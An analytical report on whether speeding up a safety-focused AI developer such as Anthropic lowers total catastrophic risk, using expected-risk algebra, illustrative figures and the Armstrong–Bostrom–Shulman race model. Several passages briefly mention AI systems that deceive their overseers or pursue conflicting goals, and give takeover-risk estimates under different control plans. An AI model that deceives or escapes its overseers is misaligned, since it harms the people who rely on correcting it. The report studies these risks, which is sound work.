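# Speeding Up a Favoured AI Developer for Safety's Sake: The Argument, Its Biases and How to Test It

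## What does it mean to speed up a favoured AI developer for safety's sake?

Speeding up a favoured AI developer for safety's sake means helping one AI company advance faster than its rivals, in the belief that it would handle dangerous AI more carefully than they would. People who hold this view expect AI to become capable of catastrophic harm, and most doubt that anyone can stop its development. If somebody will build such systems anyway, it matters a lot who builds them first.

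A frontier developer, which people in the field also call a lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the standard examples. In a 2023 statement of its strategy, Anthropic named three ingredients that predictably make models better: training data, computing power and improved algorithms. In the mid-2010s, the computation used for the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. Capabilities work is any work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply, and much of it consists of improving one of those ingredients. An engineer who trains the same model with half the chips has done capabilities work, even though the model can do nothing new, because the company can use the other half to train a bigger one.

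Safety work aims to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. One worry is that people would struggle to spot the mistakes of a system more competent than themselves. Anthropic compared this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. If such a system pursued goals that conflicted with those of the people overseeing it, they might find out too late. Getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem. Anthropic also had a more ordinary concern, that very fast progress would upset employment and the balance of power between nations, and that this upheaval would make careful engineering harder.

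Safety work and capabilities work overlap, so a single project can lower the risk from one model and also bring the next, more powerful one closer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. This makes the model better behaved and the product more valuable. Safety researchers have long argued over whether the technique counts as safety research. Anthropic answered that it does, because later safety methods grew out of it.

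The AI race is the competition among frontier developers for customers, investors, researchers and chips. A developer's lead is the time the runner-up needs to reach its current capability. A developer with a six-month lead could use those months to extend its advantage. It could also spend them, which means slowing down to do safety work for as long as nobody overtakes it.

A theory of impact is a stated chain of causes by which a piece of work is supposed to make the world better. For the engineer who halved the cost of training to make a catastrophe less likely, the saving has to bring her company's next model forward by more than it brings forward the models of rivals who may copy the method. The company then has to hold a longer lead when AI becomes dangerous, its managers have to use that lead for safety work, and that work has to succeed. If any link fails, her work has only sped up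 AI.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says it is good for safety-minded people to support a careful AI company may be making any of three claims. Each needs different evidence, so it helps to name them.

The existence claim is that the world is better off with a careful developer near the frontier than with none. It would justify a lawyer's work drafting a charter that lets outside trustees, as well as investors, choose the developer's board.

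The workplace claim is that some safety research goes better inside such a company than outside it. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks. The claim would justify one of them taking a job at the company if they needed to study large models before their public release.

The rest of this report is about the speed claim, which is that people should make the careful developer faster so that it leads. This claim would justify the engineer's work on cheaper training because that work brings the company's next model forward.

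A person can hold any of these claims without the others. A researcher can join a company's safety team and still argue that the company should slow down. An investor can want the company to win while having no opinion about where interpretability research should happen. But the claims do overlap, because a careful developer needs to do capabilities work to stay near the frontier. Anyone who accepts the existence claim has therefore already accepted some of that work.

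The existence claim and the speed claim treat acceleration differently. On the existence claim, capabilities work is only a way for the company to keep its position, and the less it needs to do, the better. On the speed claim, the acceleration is itself the benefit, and more of it is better. One can ask whether the engineer's work would still be worth doing if the company had already drawn level with its strongest rival. Someone who relies only on the existence claim should answer that it would be worth little or nothing. In practice the question is hard to settle, because the rivals are also moving and nobody knows how much progress the company will need next year to keep up. A company can go on describing its acceleration as necessary to keep up long after it has taken the lead.

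Anthropic's 2023 statement combines the existence claim and the workplace claim, though it is easy to read the speed claim into it as well. Anthropic wrote that a major reason for its existence was the need to do safety research on frontier systems, since large models differ in kind from small ones. That required an institution able to work with large models and willing to put safety first. Anthropic was wary about speed. It called for "every effort" to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies. It weighed that danger against the downside of excessive caution, which would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. It did not count going faster than rivals as a good in itself in that trade-off.

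### From favoured technologies to favoured companies

The speed claim descends from an earlier proposal about technologies. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002), a philosopher then at Oxford, surveyed ways in which humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its potential, including nuclear war, self-replicating nanotechnology, and a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the whole solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast different technologies arrived and in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others.

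Bostrom illustrated the idea with nanotechnology. A destructive nanobot looked considerably easier to build than a defence against it, so the world would pass through a period of vulnerability unless people sped up work on the defence. According to *Differential progress*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online reference pages, Bostrom offered the idea as an alternative to the view that technological progress as a whole should slow down. The practice may be much older than the name. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the Mohists of China's Warring States period, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and spread knowledge of defensive warfare so that aggression would no longer be worthwhile.

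Applying Bostrom's principle to companies is a bigger step than it looks. A city wall is defensive by nature, but two frontier models from different companies are nearly the same technology. If one is safer in the world than the other, much of the difference lies in the people who train it, test it and decide when to release it. The case for accelerating a company therefore depends on a forecast of how its managers will behave under pressure years from now, which Bostrom's principle does not supply. The step was still a natural one for people who already thought in terms of relative speed. *Ideas for AI labs*, a reading list on what developers and others might do about AI risk, lists "Differentially accelerate safer labs" without elaboration.

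By then, a different lab was already seen as the safer one. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, partly to create a safer alternative to Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. A group of OpenAI researchers left after a dispute with its leadership and founded Anthropic in 2021, promising to put safety first. Much of the goodwill of people worried about AI risk then shifted from OpenAI to Anthropic.

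When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which then became a rival, it kept the capabilities they had helped build, even if they could take some of them along. By Anthropic's own account, members of its founding team had worked out scaling laws in 2019, which describe how a model improves with size and data, and the team had then led the training of GPT-3. Many of the people who sped up OpenAI before 2021 because they thought it was the careful developer believed a few years later that they had sped up the wrong one. "Favoured developer" therefore refers to what a person believes at a given time, and the acceleration is permanent even if that belief changes.

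Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest early description of what such a company might achieve. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky (2023) listed the four kinds of intervention he thought most promising: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a "successful, careful AI lab", and information security. He described a small and a large version of success, which correspond to different claims.

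In the small version, the lab is only moderately competitive but much more concerned about alignment than its peers. It earns money and spends part of it on safety. It develops good governance and security practices, which other labs can copy more easily than they could invent their own, and it gives people who care about alignment experience and credibility they can later use elsewhere. It does little to speed up the field, because it never releases anything more advanced than what others have already released. All of this supports the existence claim, and the argument treats speeding up the field only as a harm to keep small.

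In the large version, the lab gets several months ahead of everyone else, and its first roughly human-level systems do huge amounts of automated alignment research before anyone catches up. Here the benefit comes from speed. The two versions can coexist, since a lab could in principle lead in private while trailing in public. But the engineer would draw opposite conclusions from them about how much speed is enough, and finding the small version persuasive is not yet a reason to believe the large one.

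Karnofsky called helping AI labs the "trickiest and highest-downside intervention" on his list. He saw no failsafe way to judge a lab's leadership. He also noted that, until AI is dangerous enough to threaten everyone, there is nearly always an argument for moving as fast as possible now to stay relevant and do good later. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and held significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. By July 2025, when the podcast host Wiblin interviewed him, he had joined Anthropic.

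### The plan of 2024

A series of April 2026 posts on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, gives one account of how the speed claim fit into what people were trying to do. *Have we already lost?* (2026), whose author had earlier helped write the blog post that set out the idea of responsible scaling policies, reconstructs the three-step plan for "victory" as insiders saw it in mid-2024.

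1. Buy time. The preferred means were red lines and voluntary conditional commitments, chiefly responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop scaling up its models if tests show dangers that it cannot yet handle.
2. Build AI that is powerful, though not too powerful, and get useful research out of it. The methods for aligning or controlling these systems could be makeshift. They only had to work on models good enough to make researchers two or three times as productive.
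3. Turn that AI labour into technical and policy solutions for the far more capable systems to come. This step received the least effort, and many people hoped simply to "wing it".

Supporters of the plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but that there might be enough political will to secure promises to pause once the situation became "truly" dangerous. They also assumed that human researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment alone, but could state the problems clearly enough for fairly weak AI systems to help.

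The speed claim played a modest part in the first step. The author called winning the race with many months to spare a "distant, dispreferred alternative" to commitments. Heavy investment in Anthropic was central, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities, practical alignment and control techniques, and early work on methods such as interpretability that AI labour might later carry further. *Have we already lost?* gives three reasons for the investment: researchers could do technical work there, the company could be the first to try out voluntary commitments, and its backers would gain a "seat at the table". These reasons fall under the workplace claim and the existence claim. None of them requires Anthropic to be ahead, although a company does have to stay close to the frontier to get a seat at the table.

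Not everyone who worked on AI safety would recognise this as their plan. A commenter on *Have we already lost?* objected that it was "the Constellation Plan", named after a Berkeley research centre that houses several AI safety groups, and not the whole field's plan. Much of the work of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, had gone into making sure other plans could proceed too. The objection is fair. The post is one participant's recollection, and its author admits to having written it very quickly. It is good evidence that an influential group reasoned this way, but we can't infer much from it about how many people outside that group agreed.

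Winning also looked distant in 2024 because, according to the third part of *Have we already lost?*, people widely believed that Anthropic's models lagged behind OpenAI's. Claude 3 Opus, which the author rates slightly above GPT-4, came out a year after it, and Anthropic had much less computing power than several competitors. Plans that depended on Anthropic having some of the world's best models seemed doubtful, and plans that needed it to hold a lead of six months to a year seemed even more doubtful.

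Two years later the author judged Anthropic competitive with OpenAI despite a continuing shortage of computing power, and found those same plans substantially more plausible. The preferred route had meanwhile got worse. The second part of *Have we already lost?* says that voluntary commitments by single companies seem unlikely to hold, because many of the policies that followed Anthropic's were weaker and Anthropic had since loosened its own. The former fallback was now called the "make Anthropic win" plan. The author estimated that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, and regretted the field's loss of independence. In 2024 Anthropic had employed less than half of that talent, though more than any other organisation.

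## When would speeding up one developer lower the total risk?

Even if Anthropic is the most careful frontier developer, the "make Anthropic win" plan could do harm, because work that puts one company ahead may also make dangerous AI arrive sooner for everyone. The plan makes sense only if a careful winner would lower the risk by more than the lost time would raise it. Its defenders have several reasons to think it would.

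### The defenders' case

The case rests mostly on comparing the possible winners of the race to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. While criticising the AI companies in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) gave a hypothetical example in which there is a 50% chance that everyone dies if Anthropic builds it and a 75% chance if xAI or Meta does. Someone who believed those figures, and thought nobody could stop the race, should want Anthropic to get there first. Dickens added that he knew nobody who held this exact view, since the people who want to race seem to put the chance of extinction at around 25% or less.

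A careful company in the lead would also have time for safety work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, described five plans that differ in how much political will exists and how much time it provides. In Plan A, countries cooperate to stretch the transition to advanced AI over about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, a leading AI company is two to nine months ahead and uses those months for alignment. In Plan D, the company as a whole cares little, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

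Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He argued that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Plan C would appeal most to a defender of speed because it requires one well-run company with a lead, but no treaty.

Speeding up one developer could also help its safety research. Anthropic argued in its 2023 statement that scientists rarely make fast progress without close contact with the thing they study. Some safety problems may appear only once a system is clever enough to understand its place in the world, or to deceive people. Researchers who work only from theory could spend years on problems that never arise and miss the ones that do. The company also wanted to build an organisation that could put new safety methods into real products quickly. These are mainly reasons to be near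 the frontier, but they also support leading if the leader's researchers see a dangerous behaviour months before it appears in anyone else's models and use that time well.

Defenders also hope that the favoured developer will influence governments and the rest of the industry. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expressed this hope in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (3 November 2025), which explains his move. He argued that frontier companies are unusually well placed to set an example of good industry practice, publish alignment research done on the newest models, demonstrate alarming AI behaviour to the public, argue for regulation and pauses with some authority, and, at the right moment, turn large amounts of AI labour over to alignment research. Carlsmith thought Anthropic unusually likely to do such things, and expected their value to outweigh its part in worsening the race.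 He also felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

He added two warnings. The comparison with a world without Anthropic can mislead, because one has to imagine what all of its current staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any story in which Anthropic does good at a significant cost to its commercial success. This second warning matters a lot for the speed claim, because a company that uses up its lead for safety's sake holds back products it could sell while its rivals catch up. The benefit defenders most want from a lead is therefore also one of the most expensive for the company to provide.

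Finally, the people who do the work gain skills and money. Karnofsky counted the experience among the benefits of a careful lab. Some of the money also reaches charities through staff donations. Thomas, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 to work on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, wrote that relatively early employees can have up to half of their equity matched three to one when they donate it. Later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. He had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of his own equity. How much these donations help with AI risk depends on which charities receive them.

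Greenblatt drew on several of these reasons in a reply to Thomas on LessWrong, where he guessed that Thomas's capabilities work at Anthropic was net good for the world. He thought that it was good for Anthropic to be more powerful and successful, that Thomas would gain useful experience, and that Thomas's influence would be positive on balance. He judged that these benefits outweighed the harm of advancing AI for other developers, but gave no figures. His view is notable because he worries a great deal about AI takeover, and because he endorses capabilities work directly, while many defences of Anthropic discuss only its safety research.

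Carlsmith's own decision is weaker evidence for the speed claim. He joined to help write the document that sets out Claude's character and values, which is not capabilities work. He thought his background suited him to this task, and that he would learn how frontier development works after years of writing about it from a distance. These reasons fall mostly under the workplace claim.

He also put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he did not think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI did not justify that risk at present, and that the only viable justification was that someone else would build it anyway.

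One could object that every developer can make this excuse, and that all of them would be better off if none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but everyone loses when they all defect. Some philosophers think that a player in such a dilemma should act as they would want all similar players to act, in which case Anthropic should stop. Carlsmith answered that some companies have said they will continue whatever anyone else does. Their choices aren't linked to Anthropic's, so Anthropic would not be stopping on behalf of the whole group. This answer works for those companies but is less convincing for rivals that would stop if Anthropic did, and a defender of speed needs to say how many such rivals there are.

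### From the argument to a condition

The reasons above pull in the same direction, but none of them says how much speed is worth buying. A little algebra helps here. Let p be the chance that the favoured developer is the first to build AI capable of catastrophe. Let rF be the chance of a catastrophe if it gets there first, and rO the chance if another developer does. The total risk is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each winner is:

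p·rF + (1 − p)·rO

Both risks have to include everything that might happen afterwards. Even if the favoured developer gets there first and behaves perfectly, a rival may still build a dangerous system three months later, and rF has to include that possibility. People who imagine the careful winner ending the race for good tend to leave it out, and so underestimate rF.

Now suppose someone speeds up the favoured developer. The chance that it wins rises by a small amount, Δp. Dangerous AI also arrives t months sooner, and each lost month adds d to the risk, because researchers and governments have had less time to prepare. The companies' conduct may change as well. Let ΔrF be the change in the favoured developer's risk and ΔrO the change in the other developers' risk, both leaving aside the effect of the earlier date, which t·d already covers. The new total is:

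(p + Δp)·(rF + ΔrF) + (1 − p − Δp)·(rO + ΔrO) + t·d

Subtracting the old total leaves the change in risk. One piece of it, Δp·(ΔrF − ΔrO), multiplies two small numbers together, so for small changes we can ignore it. To first order, speeding up the favoured developer therefore lowers the total risk only if:

Δp·(rO − rF) > t·d + p·ΔrF + (1 − p)·ΔrO

The left side is the benefit of making a careful winner more likely. The right side is the risk added by the lost time plus the effect of any change in conduct. If the favoured developer uses its lead for safety work, ΔrF is negative and the condition is easier to meet. If it uses the lead to move even faster, with less testing, ΔrF may be positive. Rivals could react to a faster competitor by skipping tests, which makes ΔrO positive, or by copying its safety practices, which makes ΔrO negative.

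If the favoured developer would be a more careful winner, as the defenders claim, rF is lower than rO. Frontier research and a well-spent lead lower rF, while published safety methods, regulation and good norms lower both rF and rO. Skills and money affect the condition only when someone uses them to change one of its quantities. An engineer who plans to do good later with what she has learned should count that good, discounted by the chance that she never does it.

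The algebra also shows that someone who expects a catastrophe with near certainty and someone who thinks it unlikely can agree about speeding up a developer, as long as they agree about the gap between developers and the harm done by lost time. The overall level of risk is therefore not enough to decide whether speeding up a developer would help.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If rF is 0.50 and rO is 0.75, as in Dickens's figures, and the favoured developer has a 30% chance of getting there first (p = 0.30), the total risk is 0.675. Raising p to 0.31 lowers the total risk to 0.6725, a reduction of a quarter of a percentage point.

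Suppose too that each lost month adds 0.005 to the risk. The gain is then cancelled if dangerous AI arrives half a month sooner. If the engineer's training method helps her company by a full point, but rivals copy it and the whole field moves three weeks ahead, she has raised the total risk.

The margin almost disappears when the two developers are closer in risk. If rF is 0.60 and rO is 0.65, the favoured developer is still safer, but an extra percentage point of p lowers the risk by only 0.0005, and the limit falls to a tenth of a month, or about three days.

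Changes in conduct can matter just as much. With p at 0.30, rivals win 70% of the time. If the extra competition makes them slightly less careful and raises rO by 0.002, the total risk rises by 0.0014, which is over half of the gain in the first example. The table includes this change and a case in which the favoured developer uses its lead well. Every row assumes that p rises from 0.30 to 0.31 and that a lost month adds 0.005 to the risk.

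| Assumptions | Reduction in total risk before counting lost time | Acceleration that cancels it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rF = 0.50, rO = 0.75, conduct unchanged | 0.0025 | 0.5 month |
| rF = 0.60, rO = 0.65, conduct unchanged | 0.0005 | 0.1 month |
| rF = 0.50, rO = 0.75, rO rises by 0.002 | 0.0011 | 0.22 month |
| rF = 0.60, rO = 0.65, rO rises by 0.002 | −0.0009 | None, as risk has already risen |
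| rF = 0.50, rO = 0.75, rF falls by 0.01 | 0.0055 | 1.1 months |

The last row is the most favourable to speed. Of its benefit, 0.003 comes from the favoured developer behaving more safely and 0.0025 from its extra chance of winning. The argument for a lead therefore depends heavily on what the developer does with it.

A lost month raises the risk whichever developer wins, but the extra care a favoured developer takes with its lead helps only if it gets there first. With p at 0.30, losing one month adds 0.005 to the total risk. To offset that through extra care alone, the favoured developer would have to lower its own risk by nearly 0.017, over three times as much. That could happen, because a month of safety work with a nearly dangerous model in hand may well be worth several ordinary months today, and many defenders of speed believe something like this. But their case depends on it being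 worth several months, since a one-for-one trade would raise the total risk.

Dickens thought that people who favour racing have lower estimates than his 50% and 75%, so lower figures are worth trying. Someone might put the total risk at 25%, give the favoured developer a 30% chance of winning, and believe it is half as dangerous as its rivals. Then rF is about 0.15 and rO about 0.29. An extra percentage point of p lowers the risk by about 0.0015, and the limit is roughly nine days. The conclusion is much the same as before, though someone this optimistic may also think that a lost month adds less risk.

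The figure of 0.005 a month is the least certain number in the example. Greenblatt's plans allow a crude check. His estimates fall by 68 percentage points between Plan E, with almost no effort, and Plan A, with ten years of it, which is nearly 0.006 a month over 120 months. The two figures agree partly by luck, because Plan A also has international cooperation and far more political will than Plan E, and its months are spent on deliberate safety work. A month in which companies carry on as usual is probably worth less. But a month just before a government is ready to act could be worth more than the average.

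Some people would go further and say that arriving sooner can make us safer. If developers slow down while chip factories keep running, unused computing power builds up, which people in the field call an overhang. Somebody could later use it all at once and jump ahead before anyone has studied the stages in between. On that view, d could be zero or negative, and the added risk from speed would shrink or vanish. But this argument would justify speeding up every developer, including the reckless ones, so it does little to support favouring one of them.

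### How big is the gap between developers?

The gain from a careful winner grows with rO − rF, so it depends heavily on how much one company's care can change the outcome. Anthropic's 2023 statement is indirectly relevant to this gap. The company said it did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and it planned for three broad possibilities.

In the optimistic scenario, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does. Both risks are small and so is the gap between them, so there is little to gain from choosing the winner. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make the systems safe with the methods available. Both risks are high, but the gap is again small because a careful company is almost as likely to fail as a careless one. Anthropic said its role in this scenario would be to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of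 dangerous AI. Extra speed is most harmful here because it reduces the time in which people might stop that development.

This leaves the intermediate scenario, in which making AI safe takes substantial effort but is achievable. A developer that works hard on safety might succeed where a lazy one fails, so the gap between them could be large. Anthropic expected its safety research to have the most effect in this scenario. The speed claim also depends on it, so someone who gives the scenario a 40% chance should scale down the gap accordingly.

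Anthropic noted that signs of the pessimistic scenario might come suddenly and be hard to spot, and said it should act as though it might be in that scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. That advice is hard to reconcile with treating more speed as good in itself.

People who disagree about capabilities work at Anthropic often disagree about this. Some distrust its leadership but still think the work does good, because they believe that moderate improvements in ordinary safety measures cut the risk substantially and that Anthropic will make more of them than its rivals. Some critics think such measures are nearly useless against superhuman systems, and argue that any AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be dangerous enough to take over. For these critics, the gap in risk between Anthropic and its rivals is close to zero. A long list of Anthropic's good safety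 practices will not change their minds, but an experiment in which fairly weak AI systems clearly advanced alignment research might.

It also matters which rival loses. rO is an average over every other developer, but a faster Anthropic may take its extra chance of winning mainly from one of them. Dickens compared Anthropic with xAI and Meta. Suppose Anthropic would instead displace the next most careful company, with a risk of 0.55. An extra percentage point of p then lowers the total risk by only 0.0005, even if the average rival's risk is 0.75. A developer that competes mostly with its nearest equal may do little to keep the most reckless company from winning.

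### Which of these quantities can anyone observe?

Some parts of the condition can be checked against public evidence. Public tests show roughly which company has the most capable released model, and release dates show roughly how far ahead it is. If an engineer's method becomes public, she can see how quickly rivals adopt it and estimate how much the field has gained. Outsiders can also see whether a company delays a product for safety reasons, how it changes its written policies, and sometimes how much of its computing power goes to safety research.

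The chance of winning is harder to estimate. Nobody knows how capable AI must be to cause a catastrophe, so a lead this year is only weak evidence of who will be ahead when AI becomes that capable. Companies also keep their best models private for a while. An engineer may know that she saved her company two weeks of training, but she can't observe how much those two weeks changed p.

Rivals' visible behaviour usually doesn't reveal its causes. If a rival shortens its testing a month after Anthropic releases a model, the release may have prompted the change, or the rival may have already planned it. Measuring ΔrO requires knowing what the rival would have done if Anthropic had been slower.

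The two levels of risk are the hardest quantities to estimate. Nobody can observe them in advance, and afterwards there will be only one outcome from one winner, which tells us little about what the odds were. Expert estimates don't help much either. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment research made no further progress, from 40–50% to 5–8%. If one expert's estimate can fall that far, we should not put much weight on a five-point difference between two companies. A general fall in risk need not change the defenders' conclusion, though. If the difference between the companies and the risk added by each lost month shrink in the same proportion, the same amount of acceleration still cancels the gain.

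We also can't observe how a developer will behave under future pressure. Carlsmith thought Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race on its own at some point, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so despite its commercial momentum. This doubt applies to both rF and ΔrF, and he had not resolved it when he decided to join the company.

An earlier comment by Greenblatt shows how easily uncertainty in numbers like these can reverse the answer. He was discussing a grant that might have sped up the AI race but also made OpenAI more careful. He wrote that if it made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, it would be an amazingly good trade. But he added that the result was quite sensitive to the exact figures, and that the real speed-up was probably far larger than 0.001%.

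He was right to add it. On a ten-year timeline, 0.001% is less than an hour. A speed-up of 1% would be more than five weeks, and if each month adds an illustrative 0.005 to the total risk, it would add about 0.006. The more careful OpenAI would have to offset all of that. Both percentages sound small, and very few people have a feel for which is closer to the truth.

The condition can make a disagreement more specific. Someone who says Anthropic's success is good for the world can state how many days of acceleration they would accept for one more point of p. If they would accept only a few days, evidence about how quickly methods spread between companies should be able to change their mind. If they would accept several months, they probably believe either that lost time hardly matters or that the company will use its lead extremely well, and they can say which.

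### Good for the world, but not the best use of a person's time

Even if the engineer concludes that her work lowers the total risk, she has not shown that she should do it. Her effect on the industry is tiny, perhaps a thousandth of a point of p and a thousandth of a month. The gain and the costs shrink together, so her work would still lower the risk. But the size of the reduction matters, because she could do something else with her career.

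Greenblatt's reply to Thomas was mostly about this choice. He began by asking whether the more relevant question was what would be best for Thomas to do, given his largely altruistic aims. He guessed that the capabilities work was net good, but said it was probably not Thomas's best choice in the long run and plausibly not his best choice even at the time, though he did not know Thomas's alternatives well. He thought such work was generally a good idea for altruistic people only if they had a very strong comparative advantage in it, which he suggested might mean being in the top 10% or 20% of people with similar motives.

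Someone can be good at a job without having a comparative advantage in it. An engineer may be better than most of her altruistic peers at training models, but outperform them by even more at designing tests for dangerous behaviour. She should then design the tests and leave the training to someone whose other options are worse. So under Greenblatt's rule, perhaps ten or twenty out of a hundred altruistic people who could do capabilities work at Anthropic should do it. A person who remembers only that Greenblatt called the work "net good" could easily think he had recommended it to all hundred.

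Thomas agreed that people should care about more than whether their effect is positive. But he thought the effects of this work were so large that knowing they are positive is often enough to rank it above many alternatives, though not all. Another commenter accepted this for alternatives in general, but not for the best few that a person would find after several days of thinking and talking to others. That seems right to me, because careful comparison matters more when effects are large, and the best alternatives may have large effects too.

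The condition gives a rough idea of how strong those alternatives could be. With Dickens's figures, making the favoured developer one percentage point more likely to win lowers the total risk by 0.0025. A safety method that every developer adopts, and that lowers each one's risk by one percentage point, lowers the total by 0.01, four times as much. It also loses less time if it does not make models more capable. This gives the engineer a definite alternative to compare with her current job, but it doesn't prove that she should switch, because finding such a method may be far more than four times as hard.

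If she turns the job down, the company will probably hire someone else, so her contribution is only the difference between her work and that person's. This makes the harm from her capabilities work smaller than it first appears, but it shrinks the benefit too, so she can't discount only the harm.

Carlsmith was not sure that joining Anthropic was the right decision, and much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. He thought this was also the most likely reason he would eventually leave. He worried that Anthropic already employed too large a share of the people who care about AI safety, which could lead to groupthink and leave other organisations short of talent. He joined despite this because he thought his particular work would go notably better there.

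Carlsmith did not think Anthropic's overall effect was decisive, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation if their own work pushes in a better direction. As a first approximation, though, he thought an employee should expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing. A safety researcher may have good grounds for thinking she is an exception, but that is harder to claim for an engineer who makes training cheaper. Her work strengthens the whole company, so its value depends on how the company uses that strength.

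Nick Joseph of Anthropic gave similar advice to people considering capabilities work at any developer. In the interview *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*, he suggested asking staff how their capabilities work leads to a better outcome, then checking the answer with the safety team and outside safety researchers. He also recommended looking at the developer's track record and governance. An applicant could also ask how much sooner the work might bring dangerous AI, since a company that has thought seriously about how its work does good should have at least a rough answer.

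## How do rival developers respond?

An engineer estimating how much sooner her work might bring dangerous AI has to consider her company's rivals, because much of the effect comes from how they respond. They may copy the company's methods, hurry their own releases to keep up, and raise more money because its success impresses investors. They may also copy its safety practices, as defenders of a careful developer hope.

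Rivals can copy methods even when a company publishes nothing. *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?* (Riggs, 2024) lists several ways this happens: outsiders can work out some details of a model by querying it, employees talk or change jobs, and new products show competitors which ideas work. For example, OpenAI once announced a model that could insert text into the middle of a document, although models of that type normally only write forwards. An outsider who had heard only that this was possible guessed a way to do it, which was to move a paragraph from each training document to the end so that the model learns to write the missing part last.

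Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a company that has fallen behind can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation), or a government can steal the leader's model outright. They place AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means resisting the best-resourced state attackers. Their paper is mainly about competition between countries, but a company loses its lead to any rival, foreign or domestic, that can copy or steal its model.

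It is harder to tell whether investment would slow rivals down or speed them up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that better AI draws more money into AI companies and chips, and ChatGPT is the usual example. If Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI, OpenAI has less to spend. But OpenAI may end up with more if Anthropic's success persuades investors that AI in general will be profitable. Riggs expected the release of Claude 3 to bring Anthropic money in both ways, partly from OpenAI's profit margins and partly through a higher valuation.

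### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI could affect safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

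Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins. If its lead over the runner-up is Δ, its safety in equilibrium is:

s = Δ/e when Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise

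Suppose the leader has chosen a safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it would then succeed with probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to undercut it.

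A team that abandons all its precautions adds one point to its score, so a lead of 0.3 equals 30% of that gain. With enmity at 1, a team with this lead has a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, its safety level doubles to 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues did not ask what happens when somebody helps one particular team, but their formula suggests an answer. The table is inferred from that formula for two teams with an enmity of 1, where the favourite starts 0.5 behind.

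| Boost to the favourite | Who leads | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Rival, by 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | Rival, by 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | Nobody | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | Favourite, by 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 1.0 | Favourite, by 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.3 | Favourite, by 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |

In this model, helping a favourite that is behind narrows the gap, and the leading rival cuts its precautions to stay in front. The risk returns to its original level only when the favourite leads by as much as it once trailed. If the favourite already leads, helping it widens the gap and lowers the risk immediately. So if Anthropic's models lagged behind OpenAI's in 2024, as many people thought, a modest boost to Anthropic would have raised the risk in the model. Once the two companies are level, a boost to either lowers the risk, and the model gives no reason to prefer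 one of them.

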